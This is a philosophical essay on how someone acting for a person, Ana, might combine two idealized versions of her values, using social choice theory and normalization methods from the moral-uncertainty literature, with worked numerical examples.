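If the set is a list of open answers, the friend has to know what Ana is undecided about. If she is wondering how much research matters to her compared with her family, every weight is a possible answer, and a mixture is as much a candidate as u or v. But if she is wondering whether to be a researcher or a clinician, a weighting of 0.5 doesn't answer her question, though she might come to see it as a reason to ask a different one. Levi's account of suspended judgment would count the mixtures as open in both cases. That fits the first case better than the second, in which Ana hasn't ruled the mixtures out but hasn't treated them as possibilities either.

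On Horne's view, a different set of answers is open. He thinks that each of a person's ideal selves has an equal claim on her, and that her actual, imperfect self may choose which of them to trust with her life. More precisely, she should do what a particular ideal self wants if she would choose to be that self knowing about all of them. The candidates are ideal selves, so Ana can choose a mixture only if one of them holds it, and a supporter of mixtures still has to find one who does.

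Horne rejects the argument that the present Ana should choose the compromise because an Ana who keeps more of her current values is closer to who she is. He doubts that counting preserved values would yield a unique winner, and he sees no way for someone who thinks all value depends on a person's attitudes to explain why a complicated life of compromise is better than the single-minded pursuit of one ideal. That also counts against the opposite prejudice, that u and v are more authentic than a mixture because they are purer. If Ana already hopes to be someone with room in her life for both kinds of work, that hope is part of her too. Beaulieu's thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) treats such personal ideals as part of a person's motivational system, and idealizing Ana in a way that gives weight to this ideal might lead to a mixture.

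### A compromise that no self would propose

When no acceptable idealization leads to the mixture, an opponent has a strong case against acting on it. The friend is supposed to be guided by Ana's values, not just any reasonable values. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, theories that tie a person's good to her desires rest on the intuition that the ends by which we judge her life should not be completely alien to her own. Neither the research Ana nor the clinic Ana holds the mixed values, and the present Ana has not adopted them. The priorities that led to the part-time post came only from the friend's own way of combining two people she might have become.

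Everything in the mixed values comes from u or v except the rate of exchange between the two, which is new. Ana's dilemma was about that rate, so it is the part the friend should be most careful not to make up.

One reply is that acting for someone differs from imitating one of her selves. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, notes the common view that choices in another person's best interests should be guided at least in part by that person's values. Because her values need only be part of the guide, fairness between the two Anas can also count. A trustee with two beneficiaries may likewise reach a settlement that neither would have drawn up, without acting for a third beneficiary.

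Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe a procedure of this kind, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament where they vote and trade. No member can compare her own life with all the others, and none has to hold the values behind the final decision.

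Voting alone wouldn't select the part-time post. If each Ana votes for her favourite, the research post and the clinic get one vote each and the part-time post gets none. If each gives two points to her favourite and one to her second choice, all three options finish with two points. If the Anas can trade, and failing to agree means a coin toss between the full-time jobs, both will accept the part-time post because they prefer it to the toss.

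Horne objects that, under such procedures, a person's ideal selves may support the same decision for different and even inconsistent reasons, which weakens the decision's authority over her. The medical experts' shared preference for the weather plan had this problem, but the two Anas don't disagree about the facts. One likes the part-time post because it includes some research and the other because it is near home, and the post has both features.

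The reply is a good defence of choosing the part-time post, but it doesn't show that the mixture belongs on the list of selves. An extrapolation describes what Ana would want after some idealization, while the settlement describes what two such Anas would accept from each other. The settlement also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the friend would otherwise send Ana abroad, the research Ana has no reason to accept the part-time post, even though u, v and all their mixtures are unchanged.

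## Does adding mixtures require comparing the scales of different extrapolations?

Adding every mixture of u and v to the set doesn't require a common scale, but picking out one mixture by its weight does. A mixture averages the numbers in u and v, which have no shared unit, so rescaling v changes which weight goes with which ranking. It doesn't change which rankings appear in the full set, because that set includes the mixtures for all the weights.

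### Why the full set needs no common scale

Suppose we replace v with kv + m, where k is positive. The new function describes an Ana who makes exactly the same choices. If u has weight a, the mixture is now

au + (1−a)(kv + m) = au + (1−a)kv + (1−a)m.

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing the rest by a + (1−a)k gives a mixture of the original u and v, in which the weight on u is

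b = a / (a + (1−a)k).

The relation is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the weight on u divided by the weight on v:

a/(1−a) = k × b/(1−b).

Each a from 0 to 1 corresponds to exactly one b from 0 to 1, and the endpoints stay the same. So the hull of u and v and the hull of u and kv + m contain different functions but give exactly the same rankings. The argument also works for more than two extrapolations if we multiply each weight by the factor for its function, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 1.

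If we multiply v by 10, the odds for each ranking are ten times as high as before.

| Weight on u, original scale | Weight on u, after multiplying v by 10 | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.091 | 0.5 | clinic |
| 0.4 | 0.870 | clinic and part-time post (tie) |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | part-time post |
| 0.6 | 0.938 | part-time post and research post (tie) |

The weights on u that favour the part-time post move from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.870–0.938. With a weight of 0.9, for instance, the research post is now worth 0.9, the clinic 1 and the part-time post 1.14. E-admissibility depends only on how each member of the set ranks the options, and some mixture ranks the part-time post first on either scale, so Ana's friend may choose it.

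The part-time post comes first for 20% of the possible weights on the original scale and for only about 7% on the new one. Nothing about Ana has changed, so the drop doesn't make the post a less reasonable choice. Anyone who counts the mixtures that favour an option, or treats all the weights as equally probable, is relying on a particular scale.

The same is true of anyone who adds only some of the mixtures and selects them by weight. Suppose the friend adds only the even mixture to u and v. On the original scale, E-admissibility permits all three options. After we multiply v by 10, the even mixture ranks the clinic first, so the rule permits only the research post and the clinic. But the choice of scale doesn't matter if the friend selects mixtures by their rankings. If the friend excludes every mixture that ranks the part-time post first or tied for first, the excluded weights on u run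 from 0.4 to 0.6 on the original scale and from 0.870 to 0.938 on the new one, but the remaining rankings are the same.

Economists use the hull in a similar way to avoid comparing different people's utilities. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2010) discusses a planner who takes the convex hull of everyone's utility functions. The planner leaves many social choices undetermined, but never has to judge whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

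Adding all the mixtures assumes that rates of exchange between u and v make sense as guides to action. If research is a vocation that Ana can't weigh against life at home, the friend may think that no rate makes sense, and so have a reason to exclude every mixture. No choice of scale could settle that disagreement, because it is about whether to trade one value against the other at all.

### Choosing a single mixture

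Multiplying v by 10 switches the even mixture's top choice from the part-time post to the clinic. The friend therefore can't act on the instruction to give u and v equal weight until someone has chosen a scale, and Ana's preferences under u and v give no reason to choose one scale over the other.

The friend can pick out a mixture without mentioning weights, by judging that two options are equally good. Suppose u ranks x above y and v ranks y above x. A mixture ranks them equally only if the odds on u are

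(v(y) − v(x)) / (u(x) − u(y)).

If we judge the research post and the clinic equally good, we must therefore give u a weight of 0.5 on the original scale, or 0.909 after multiplying v by 10. Both weights produce the same ranking. But the judgment is itself an intertheoretic comparison, because it implies that what Ana gains under u by going abroad exactly balances what she loses under v.

Could a cleverer rule produce a complete ranking without any comparison? A theorem of Amartya Sen's, which extends Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, rules out most of the attractive candidates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Arrow showed that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

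- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- It ranks x above y whenever everyone does.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two options.
- It doesn't simply follow one person whenever that person has a preference.

Sen showed that replacing the rankings with utility functions doesn't help if we may still rescale each person's function separately. Roberts (2006) explains why in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. A utility function contains more information than a ranking only when there are at least three options, because we can then ask how far one lies between the other two. The fourth condition requires the rule to compare options two at a time, so the rule can't use that information.

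If we treat u and v as two people, a rule that meets the other conditions and is unaffected by rescaling them must always follow u or always follow v. Ana's friend can avoid this by giving up one of the conditions. A rule that records only the preferences u and v share gives up completeness. A rule that sets each function's best available option at 1 and its worst at 0 gives up the fourth condition, because a new option can change the scale and so reverse the order of two old ones. Otherwise, the friend has to compare u with v, though the comparison need not be exact.

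### Rough comparisons

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, developed a range of assumptions between being able to fully compare different people's welfare and not being able to compare it at all. Economists had mostly assumed one extreme or the other. Many ordinary judgments seem to need only partial comparability. For example, we can accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to match everyone's utilities exactly (Sen 1999, a Nobel lecture).

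Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains how Sen ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities while specifying only a convex range of possible weights. One outcome is better than another if its weighted sum is higher for all the weights in the range. This method can rank more pairs of outcomes than requiring unanimity would, but fewer than using a single set of weights would.

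Ana could face a case like Nero's. Suppose her employer offers a change to the part-time post that would raise its value under u from 0.6 to 0.65 but lower its value under v from 0.6 to 0.1. The two versions of Ana disagree about the change, so it is neither better nor worse according to the whole hull. But the loss of 0.5 is ten times the gain of 0.05, so only mixtures that give u more than ten times the weight of v favour the change. If the friend is confident that u's weight is well below ten times v's, the friend can reject the change without knowing the exact ratio.

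For Ana's original choice, narrowing the range has the following effects.

| Ratio of the weight on u to the weight on v | Weight on u | Options that some mixture in the range ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 to 2 | 0.333 to 0.667 | A, B, C |
| 0.8 to 2 | 0.444 to 0.667 | A, C |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.474 to 0.524 | C |

If the friend knows only that the ratio is between 1/2 and 2, they can't rule out any option. If the ratio is at least 0.8, the clinic is worth at most 0.556 under any mixture, which is less than 0.6, so the friend can rule it out. If the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1, every mixture ranks the part-time post first, so even the unanimity rule permits the friend to choose it.

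Sen remarks that limited comparisons are often enough for a decision. In Ana's case, the better the compromise is, the less precise the comparison has to be. If C is worth c under both u and v, and c is more than 0.5, C ranks first as long as the ratio is between (1−c)/c and c/(1−c). For the part-time post these limits are 2/3 and 3/2, so the friend could be wrong by a factor of almost 1.5 in either direction and still choose the right option. For a compromise worth 0.9 to both versions of Ana, the factor is 9.

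A result from Danan and colleagues' generalization of Harsanyi's theorem implies that a convex range of weights can model a wide class of rough comparisons. Suppose the friend wants a ranking that preserves every comparison on which u and v agree, and that may be incomplete but otherwise meets the usual conditions for expected utility. Any such ranking corresponds to a convex set of weights on u and v.

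Ana may also be better placed than Nero's subjects to make rough comparisons. Pivato argues that people regularly compare different versions of themselves. Someone who remembers enjoying the piano less as a teenager is comparing a past self with the present one. Someone who saves money expects a future self to benefit more from it, and someone who decides whether to get an education is choosing between possible future selves. Pivato infers that people have at least some ability to compare minds that differ from their present one. But a person's memories cover only selves that existed, and u and v describe two selves that may never exist. Pivato's comparisons are also about well-being, so the friend would still have to decide how much weight to give a difference in well-being.

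### When precise weights are not enough

A precise ratio settles the choice only if u and v are also precise. Suppose the Ana described by u hasn't made up her mind about the part-time post, so its value under u could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Under v it is still worth 0.6. The even mixture then gives it a value between 0.45 and 0.75, while each full-time job is worth 0.5, so we can't tell whether the part-time post ranks above them. More generally, in the model that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon proposed in 2010, a rule that combines people's sets of utility functions and meets their conditions can produce a single utility function only if every person who affects the result has a single utility function.

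The friend may think there is a correct ratio but not know what it is. Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones that we lack the information to make, and argues that in the second case we can try to estimate what is missing. A natural way to estimate the ratio is to average the possibilities, but the average depends on the choice of unit.

Suppose the friend thinks it equally likely that a unit of v is worth four units of u or a quarter of a unit of u. There are at least three ways to average.

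- Measured in units of u, a unit of v is worth 2.125 on average. This gives u a weight of 0.32, and the clinic comes first.
- Measured in units of v, a unit of u is worth 2.125 on average. This gives u a weight of 0.68, and the research post comes first.
- The two possibilities correspond to weights on u of 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, and the part-time post comes first.

So the same beliefs about the ratio lead to three different careers. The friend can avoid choosing between the averages by keeping the whole range of weights, from 0.2 to 0.8, but then E-admissibility permits all three options.

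### Excluding the original extrapolations

When the friend restricts the ratio to between 0.9 and 1.1, the set no longer contains u or v, the two admissible extrapolations the friend began with, because each gives the other no weight. E-admissibility forbids the part-time post for the set {u, v} but permits only that post for the restricted set.

Comparing scales can't justify this change by itself. Suppose the friend learns that going abroad matters as much under u as the clinic does under v. The friend then knows how much is at stake under each extrapolation, but this isn't evidence that u should guide action less than before. To get from the comparison to a ratio near 1, the friend also has to assume that u and v should count about equally.

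Social choice theory separates these two steps. Roberts reports a theorem of Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers for the case where we can compare people's gains and losses but not how well off they are. Rules that meet Arrow's conditions, suitably adapted, then rank options by a weighted sum of utilities, except perhaps when the sums are equal. The weights can differ from person to person. They must be equal only if we also require the rule to treat people symmetrically.

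That requirement is easy to accept for a society, since nobody expects a fair social ranking to match one citizen's preferences, but it is less obvious for Ana. If u and v are rival accounts of what she wants, the friend has no reason to discard both in favour of an average that neither account supports. But if they describe two parts of Ana that should both count in every decision, a ranking that ignores one part is unfair to her, so it makes sense to exclude u and v and keep the mixtures between them.

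The friend could instead keep u and v in the set along with the narrow range of mixtures. E-admissibility would then permit all three options and the unanimity rule would permit none, as with the whole hull, so the rough comparison would not affect the verdicts.

A better compromise is to use the comparison later. The friend first applies E-admissibility to the whole hull, which permits all three options, and then uses the narrow range to choose among them. This recommends the part-time post without implying that it would be wrong to follow u or v. It also fits Bradley's view about maximality, that a rule for removing bad options needn't identify the best one.

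### Maximin and minimax regret

Some rules select a compromise without adding any mixtures, but they need a common scale for a different reason. Maximin selects the option whose lowest value across the set is highest. An option's regret under a utility function is how far it falls short of the best available option, and *minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret across the set is smallest.

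| Option | Regret under u | Regret under v | Largest regret | Regret under 10v | Largest regret, with 10v in place of v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: research post | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B: clinic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: part-time post | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |

Minimax regret selects the part-time post on the original scale and the clinic after we multiply v by 10. It switches when the factor passes 2.5, where the part-time post's regret under v reaches 1. The even mixture switches to the clinic sooner, at a factor of 1.5, so in this example minimax regret is less sensitive to errors in the scale.

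Adding mixtures makes no difference to minimax regret. The best value available under a mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values under u and v, so an option's regret under the mixture is at most the weighted average of its regrets under u and v. That average can't exceed the larger of the two regrets, so an option's largest regret across the hull always occurs at u or v, just as its lowest value does under maximin.

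Adding a constant to v doesn't affect minimax regret, because the constant cancels when we subtract one value from another. But it can change what maximin selects. If we subtract 1 from v, its values become −1 for the research post, 0 for the clinic and −0.4 for the part-time post. The lowest values across u and v are then −1, 0 and −0.4, so maximin selects the clinic instead of the part-time post. Multiplying v by 10 doesn't change the selection here, but multiplication can change it in other cases. For example, suppose another offer is worth 0.7 under u and 0.5 under v. Its lowest value is 0.5, so maximin ranks it below the part-time post, whose lowest value is 0.6. If we double v, the offer's lowest value rises to 0.7 while the part-time post's stays at 0.6, so maximin ranks the offer higher.

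The difference reflects two kinds of comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines for people. Summing utilities requires comparing gains and losses, and so does minimax regret. Maximin requires comparing levels, meaning how well off one person is in one situation with how well off another person is in another. To apply it to Ana, the friend would have to judge whether the Ana described by u is worse off at the clinic than the Ana described by v is abroad. Subtracting 1 from v amounts to assuming that the Ana described by v is never better off than the Ana described by u, whatever each of them does. Maximin then considers only v and picks the option v ranks highest.

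The table below shows what can change the verdict of each rule.

| Rule | Adding mixtures | Rescaling v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | no change | no change |
| Maximality | no change | no change |
| E-admissibility | can change | no change, for {u, v} or the full hull |
| Maximin | no change | can change |
| Minimax regret | no change | can change if we multiply v, but not if we add a constant |
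| Equal mixture | can change if we average over the enlarged set | can change if we multiply v, but not if we add a constant |

The last row depends on which functions the friend averages. If the friend always averages the original u and v, adding other functions to the set has no effect. But if the friend averages every member of the set, and someone adds a mixture with a weight of 0.9 on u, the average of the three functions gives u a weight of about 0.63, and the research post comes first. To prevent this, the friend would have to know which extrapolations are original and which are mixtures.

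Unanimity, maximality and E-admissibility only compare values from the same function. Maximin and minimax regret compare a number from u with a number from v, and rescaling one of the functions can change which is larger. So a friend who rejects mixtures because there is no common scale can't consistently use maximin or minimax regret to reach the part-time post, but can use maximality.

### Extrapolations that are exactly opposed

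Suppose the part-time post is worth 0.6 under u but only 0.4 under v. The two versions of Ana now disagree about everything, because v assigns each option the value 1 − u. A mixture with weight a on u is

au + (1−a)(1−u) = (2a−1)u + (1−a).

If a is more than 0.5, the mixture is a rescaling of u. If a is less than 0.5, the mixture ranks the options as v does. If a is 0.5, it gives every option the same value. The hull therefore contains only three rankings, those of u and v and complete indifference. Multiplying v by 10 moves the indifferent mixture from a = 0.5 to about a = 0.909 but doesn't remove it.

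According to this mixture, every option ties for best, so E-admissibility applied to the hull permits everything. But the friend can't use the indifferent mixture to justify something that both versions of Ana would consider a mistake, because when u and v are exactly opposed, an option that is worse under one is always better under the other. Still, it is strange to say that Ana may not care what happens to her when both ways of idealizing her lead to definite preferences. Someone who holds that every mixture is admissible has to accept this or exclude the indifferent mixture, which would make the set no longer convex.

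The indifferent mixture also poorly describes someone halfway between u and v. Suppose one version of Ana wants to travel as much as possible and the other as little as possible. An Ana with intermediate values would probably like a moderate amount of travel. But if u and v are exactly opposed, the hull contains only the travel-loving ranking, the travel-hating ranking and indifference, none of which puts a moderate amount above both extremes.

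Danan and colleagues describe a condition of minimal agreement that excludes such cases. For people with complete rankings, it requires at least one pair of lotteries in which everyone prefers the same one. If u and v both rank one lottery above another, every mixture does too, so no mixture can rank all lotteries equally. Ana's original choice meets the condition because both versions of her prefer the part-time post to a coin toss between the full-time jobs.

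With three or more extrapolations, a mixture can be indifferent even if no two of them are exactly opposed. Suppose each of three extrapolations assigns 1 to a different career and 0 to the other two. Any two of them prefer a coin toss between their favourites to the third career, so no two are exactly opposed, but an equal mixture of all three assigns 1/3 to every career.

Rough comparisons are of little use when extrapolations are exactly opposed and about equally strong. If the ratio of u's weight to v's could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, some mixtures rank the options as u does and others as v does, so the friend still can't tell which to choose. If the ratio is between 1.1 and 1.3, every mixture ranks them as u does. Rough comparisons help little more when the extrapolations are almost opposed. If the part-time post were worth 0.6 under u and 0.41 under v, it would come first only for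 ratios between about 0.983 and 1.025. To justify choosing it by unanimity, the friend would have to know the ratio to within about 2%.

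## How could two extrapolations be put on a common scale?

To act on one mixture of u and v, or on a narrow range of them, Ana's friend has to compare a gain under u with a gain under v. Most proposals for doing this come from work on moral uncertainty. Someone who is 80% confident in one moral theory and 20% confident in another might weigh what is at stake on each theory by their confidence in that theory, much as they would weigh the possible results of a lottery by their probabilities. Philosophers who recommend this have the same problem as Ana's friend, because the numbers that represent each theory have an arbitrary unit.

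Statistical methods use only the spread of a function's values. Substantive methods use what the values are about, and set the scale by something that matters equally on both theories.

### Six ways to measure spread

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating all moral theories as if they agreed about how good the best available option is and how bad the worst is. Ana's first table followed this rule by giving the best option 1 and the worst 0. Lockhart compared the rule to counting every qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voters feel. Andrew Sepielli objected in 2013 that the choice was arbitrary, since we could just as well equalize the gap between the mean and the maximum. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint in 1970 about using the same rule for people's utilities.

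Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare six rules of this kind. Each rule divides a utility function by one of these measures of spread:

- the range, which is the maximum minus the minimum
- the maximum minus the mean
- the mean minus the minimum
- the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean)
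- the mean difference, which is the average gap between two options picked at random
- the median deviation, which is the average distance from the median.

In Ana's original choice, v has the same three values as u in a different order, so all six rules leave u and v on their existing scales, and the even mixture ranks the part-time post first. To see the rules disagree, suppose her friend has four other options: a research post, running the clinic alone, running it with a partner, and an office job. The research Ana wants only the research post, so u = (1, 0, 0, 0). The clinic Ana likes both ways of running the clinic equally, so v = (0, 1, 1, 0). If all four options count equally, the results are as follows.

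| Measure made equal | For u | For v | Even mixture after rescaling | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | research and both clinic options (tie) |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67, 1, 1, 0 | both clinic options |
| Mean minus minimum | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | research |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.5 | 1.15, 1, 1, 0 | research |
| Mean difference | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.33, 1, 1, 0 | research |
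| Median deviation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | research |

For instance, dividing u by 0.433 makes the research post worth 2.31, and dividing v by 0.5 makes each clinic option worth 2. The averages are then 1.15 for the research post and 1 for each clinic option. All six rules are meant to treat u and v equally, so the friend needs a reason to prefer one.

### What each rule is for

Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but reached a different view. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he finds the gap between the mean and the maximum the most appealing measure. An agent can expect the mean if it chooses at random and gets the maximum if it chooses well, so the gap measures what good choices can achieve. The gap is also the most utility that someone who knew nothing about her own utility function should be willing to give up to learn it, because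 she could otherwise only choose at random, and learning it would let her choose the best option. Equalizing the gap therefore makes it equally valuable to find out what Ana wants, whether the answer turns out to be u or v.

But this rule can give a function and its mirror image different amounts of influence. If we turn u upside down, so one option is worth 0 and the other three are worth 1, the gap between the mean and the maximum falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Differences in value then count three times as much as before. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a function and its mirror image should have the same influence. They also reject the gap between the minimum and the mean, because it has the opposite bias. Armstrong would defend the asymmetry as deliberate, because an agent's job is to reach the best outcome. He also worries that a scale based on the worst outcome could leave an agent open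 to extortion.

The case for variance rests on the idea that theories with equal probability should have equal influence on decisions, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call "equal say". They represent each utility function as a point in a space with one dimension for each option. Functions that give every option the same value lie on a straight line through this space and have no influence on any decision. The further a function is from the line, the more influence it has. The nearest point on the line gives every option the function's mean value, so the ordinary distance to the line is proportional to the standard deviation, and functions at equal distances have equal variances.

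The argument depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the differences for all the options, the nearest point on the line is at the median, which gives the rule based on median deviation. If we count only the largest difference, the nearest point is halfway between the maximum and the minimum, which gives Lockhart's rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this choice is not obviously correct.

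Another argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote will decide an election. Suppose we slightly raise the probability of a theory without knowing what the other theories recommend. The chance that this changes the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. If we count only how often the theory changes the result, equal say requires equalizing the mean difference, which is the average gap between two randomly chosen options. But a theory's supporters should care more about changes that bring a larger gain, and the gain is also proportional to the gap. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives a quantity proportional to the square of the gap. The average squared gap between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so on this measure equal say requires equalizing the variance.

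The principle of equal say counts against Lockhart's rule when one function sorts options into just two groups. Suppose the clinic Ana believes she must never sell the clinic, and v gives 1 to the 50 possible plans that keep it and 0 to the 50 that sell it. Under u, one plan is worth 1, another is worth 0, and half of the other 98 are worth 0.51 and half 0.49. The friend must choose between a plan that sells the clinic and is worth 0.51 under u, and one that keeps it and is worth 0.49. If the ranges are equal, as Lockhart's rule requires, selling is better only if u has more than 50 times the weight of v. If the variances are equal instead, about seven times the weight is enough.

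Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with limits at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. If the two theories were scaled to equal ranges, she would not be allowed to lie to a murderer to save her family, because the lie would count as just as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony.

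### Which options count, and how much

All of the rules except equal range can give a different result if someone splits one option into two. Suppose the friend treats running the clinic under its old name and running it under a new name as separate options, although neither version of Ana cares about the name. Her original choice then becomes u = (1, 0, 0, 0.6) and v = (0, 1, 1, 0.6), with the part-time post listed last. The ranges haven't changed, and equalizing either the ranges or the variances still puts the part-time post first. But equalizing the gap between the mean and the maximum now puts the clinic first, and equalizing the gap between the minimum and the mean puts the research post first.

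MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that each option needs a weight, and that when we divide an option, its versions share that weight. If the clinic had a weight of 1/3, each of its two versions gets 1/6, and the results are the same as before the division. This works, but it requires a reason for the original weights. A friend who gave the clinic a weight of 1/2 and the other two jobs 1/4 each would get the same results as the friend who counted the clinic twice.

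Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest taking the weights from the decision-maker's prior probabilities, meaning how likely each option was before any evidence. These probabilities don't change as the person learns more, so the scale doesn't either. For Ana, we would still have to decide whether to use hers or her friend's.

Armstrong thinks irrelevant information is a serious problem for equalizing variance. Suppose Ana's friend will face one of two equally likely yes-or-no decisions, the first of which matters only under u and the second only under v. If all the friend's possible plans count equally, u and v have the same variance. Now suppose the second decision would arrive in a letter in blue or black ink, with equal chances, and the friend can plan a different answer for each colour. Many of the new plans combine a yes for one colour with a no for the other, so their values under v are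 closer to the middle. The standard deviation of v falls by about 29%, and equalizing the variances then makes v count about 41% more, although nobody cares about the ink. Giving no weight to plans that depend on the ink would solve this, but there are endless other details to exclude. Armstrong concludes that none of the rules is best in every way, and notes that the crudest of them, equal range, has the best formal properties.

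Some utility functions have no maximum or minimum. One version of Ana might think it always better to treat one more patient, however many she has already treated. Lockhart's rule still works for a short list of jobs, since one of them must be best, but it can't set a scale for all possible options. Equalizing variance sometimes can. If the possible values are 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the mean and the variance are both 2. But if the values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same weights, each option adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite and the variance is undefined.

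### One scale for each decision, or one for all of them

Lockhart's rule sets a new scale for each decision, and Sepielli blamed this for several of the rule's faults. Under it, no decision can matter more on one theory than on another. The same two options can also be further apart on one theory than on another in one decision, but not in the next.

With three theories, setting a new scale for each choice can also lead to a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example in which the theories have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. We can adapt it by using these numbers as the weights of three extrapolations of Ana, which rank three jobs, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the extrapolation with weight 0.4 ranks them Z, Y, X. One of the others ranks them X, Z, Y, and the last ranks them Y, X, Z. When only two jobs are available, each extrapolation gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other,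 so we can compare the jobs by adding up the weights. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

Even with two extrapolations, changing the scale between decisions can leave both versions of Ana worse off. Suppose her friend makes two decisions whose values add together.

| Decision | Option | u | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| First | 2 | 6 | 1 |
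| First | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the friend equalizes the ranges within the first decision, option 1 is worth 1 under u and 0 under v, while option 2 is worth 0.6 under u and 1 under v. The friend therefore chooses option 2, and by symmetry chooses it again in the second decision. These choices give a total of 7 under each function, but choosing option 1 both times would have given 10 under each. Equalizing the variances within each decision gives the same result.

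Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, considers Lockhart's rule fatally flawed because it can require a course of action that is worse according to every theory. According to Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, variance normalization and several other methods that avoid comparing theories can also recommend a series of choices that every theory ranks as worse. In Ana's example, using a single scale for both decisions avoids this problem, because a mixture never reverses a preference that u and v share.

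Defenders of variance disagree about whether to change the scale between decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer one scale for all decisions, which allows some decisions to matter more on one theory than on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer a new scale each time, because nobody knows where an option ranks among all possible options. They use variance only for theories that can't be compared, so they think changing the scale doesn't misrepresent how the theories compare. For Ana, a reasonable compromise would be one scale for the decisions her friend expects to make for her. The friend can list those decisions, and a single scale prevents them from working against each other.

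### Equal say between versions of one person

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that "one cannot be unfair to a theory". According to this objection, we can be unfair to people, but it isn't unfair to let other theories decide when little is at stake on one theory. The three disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they agree that it could help us choose a scale when there is no true comparison, or when we want to stop an improbable theory with enormous stakes from deciding everything.

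Ana's extrapolations differ from both rival voters and rival theories. Fairness between u and v matters if they describe two selves who each have a claim on her future. But if they are two attempts to work out what one person wants, the friend should care more about the attempt under which more is at stake for Ana.

Giving two extrapolations equal say can hide a difference in how much the person cares under each. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with Meursault, named after the narrator of Camus's *The Stranger*, who gradually loses his moral beliefs. He stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. A statistical rule implies that his remaining values grow to make up for the ones he has lost, until they suddenly vanish at the last stage, although it seems natural to say that he cares less at each stage.

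Ana might similarly grow more detached from work as she reflects, until she only slightly prefers the research post to the clinic. If the relative sizes of her preferences among the jobs stay the same, every statistical rule gives this faint preference the same influence as a strong one. Her detachment might still show in other choices. She might now be unwilling to give up one holiday for the research post, when she would once have given up ten. A list that contains only jobs leaves this information out. If none of her choices changed, a defender of these rules could reply that it isn't clear what has faded.

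The same book describes two forms of utilitarianism that assign the same value to human lives, but only one also assigns value to animals. Suppose 100 humans are worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals brings the total to 500 on the theory that counts them. If we equalize the ranges, the humans are worth 100 on one theory but only 20 on the other. That seems wrong, since the theories differ only about animals. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that we can't use statistical rules to find out how theories really compare, because these rules ignore what the theories value.

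### Shared values as a yardstick

The philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested looking for options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as a unit. To find such options, Sepielli proposed in 2009 that if the ratio between two differences in value is the same on both theories, we can treat each difference as the same size on both.

*Moral Uncertainty* shows that this test contradicts itself. Suppose one theory values every year of life equally, while another measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. A drug can give two 16-year-olds nine more years each. On each theory, treating both people is twice as good as treating one, so by Sepielli's test the value of treating one must be the same on the two theories. That value is 25 − 16 = 9 units on the first theory and √25 − √16 = 1 unit on the second. If the two people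 are 64 instead, it is 73 − 64 = 9 units on the first theory and √73 − √64, or about 0.54 units, on the second. One unit of the second theory then equals 9 units of the first in one case and about 16.5 in the other. Sepielli abandoned the proposal for this reason.

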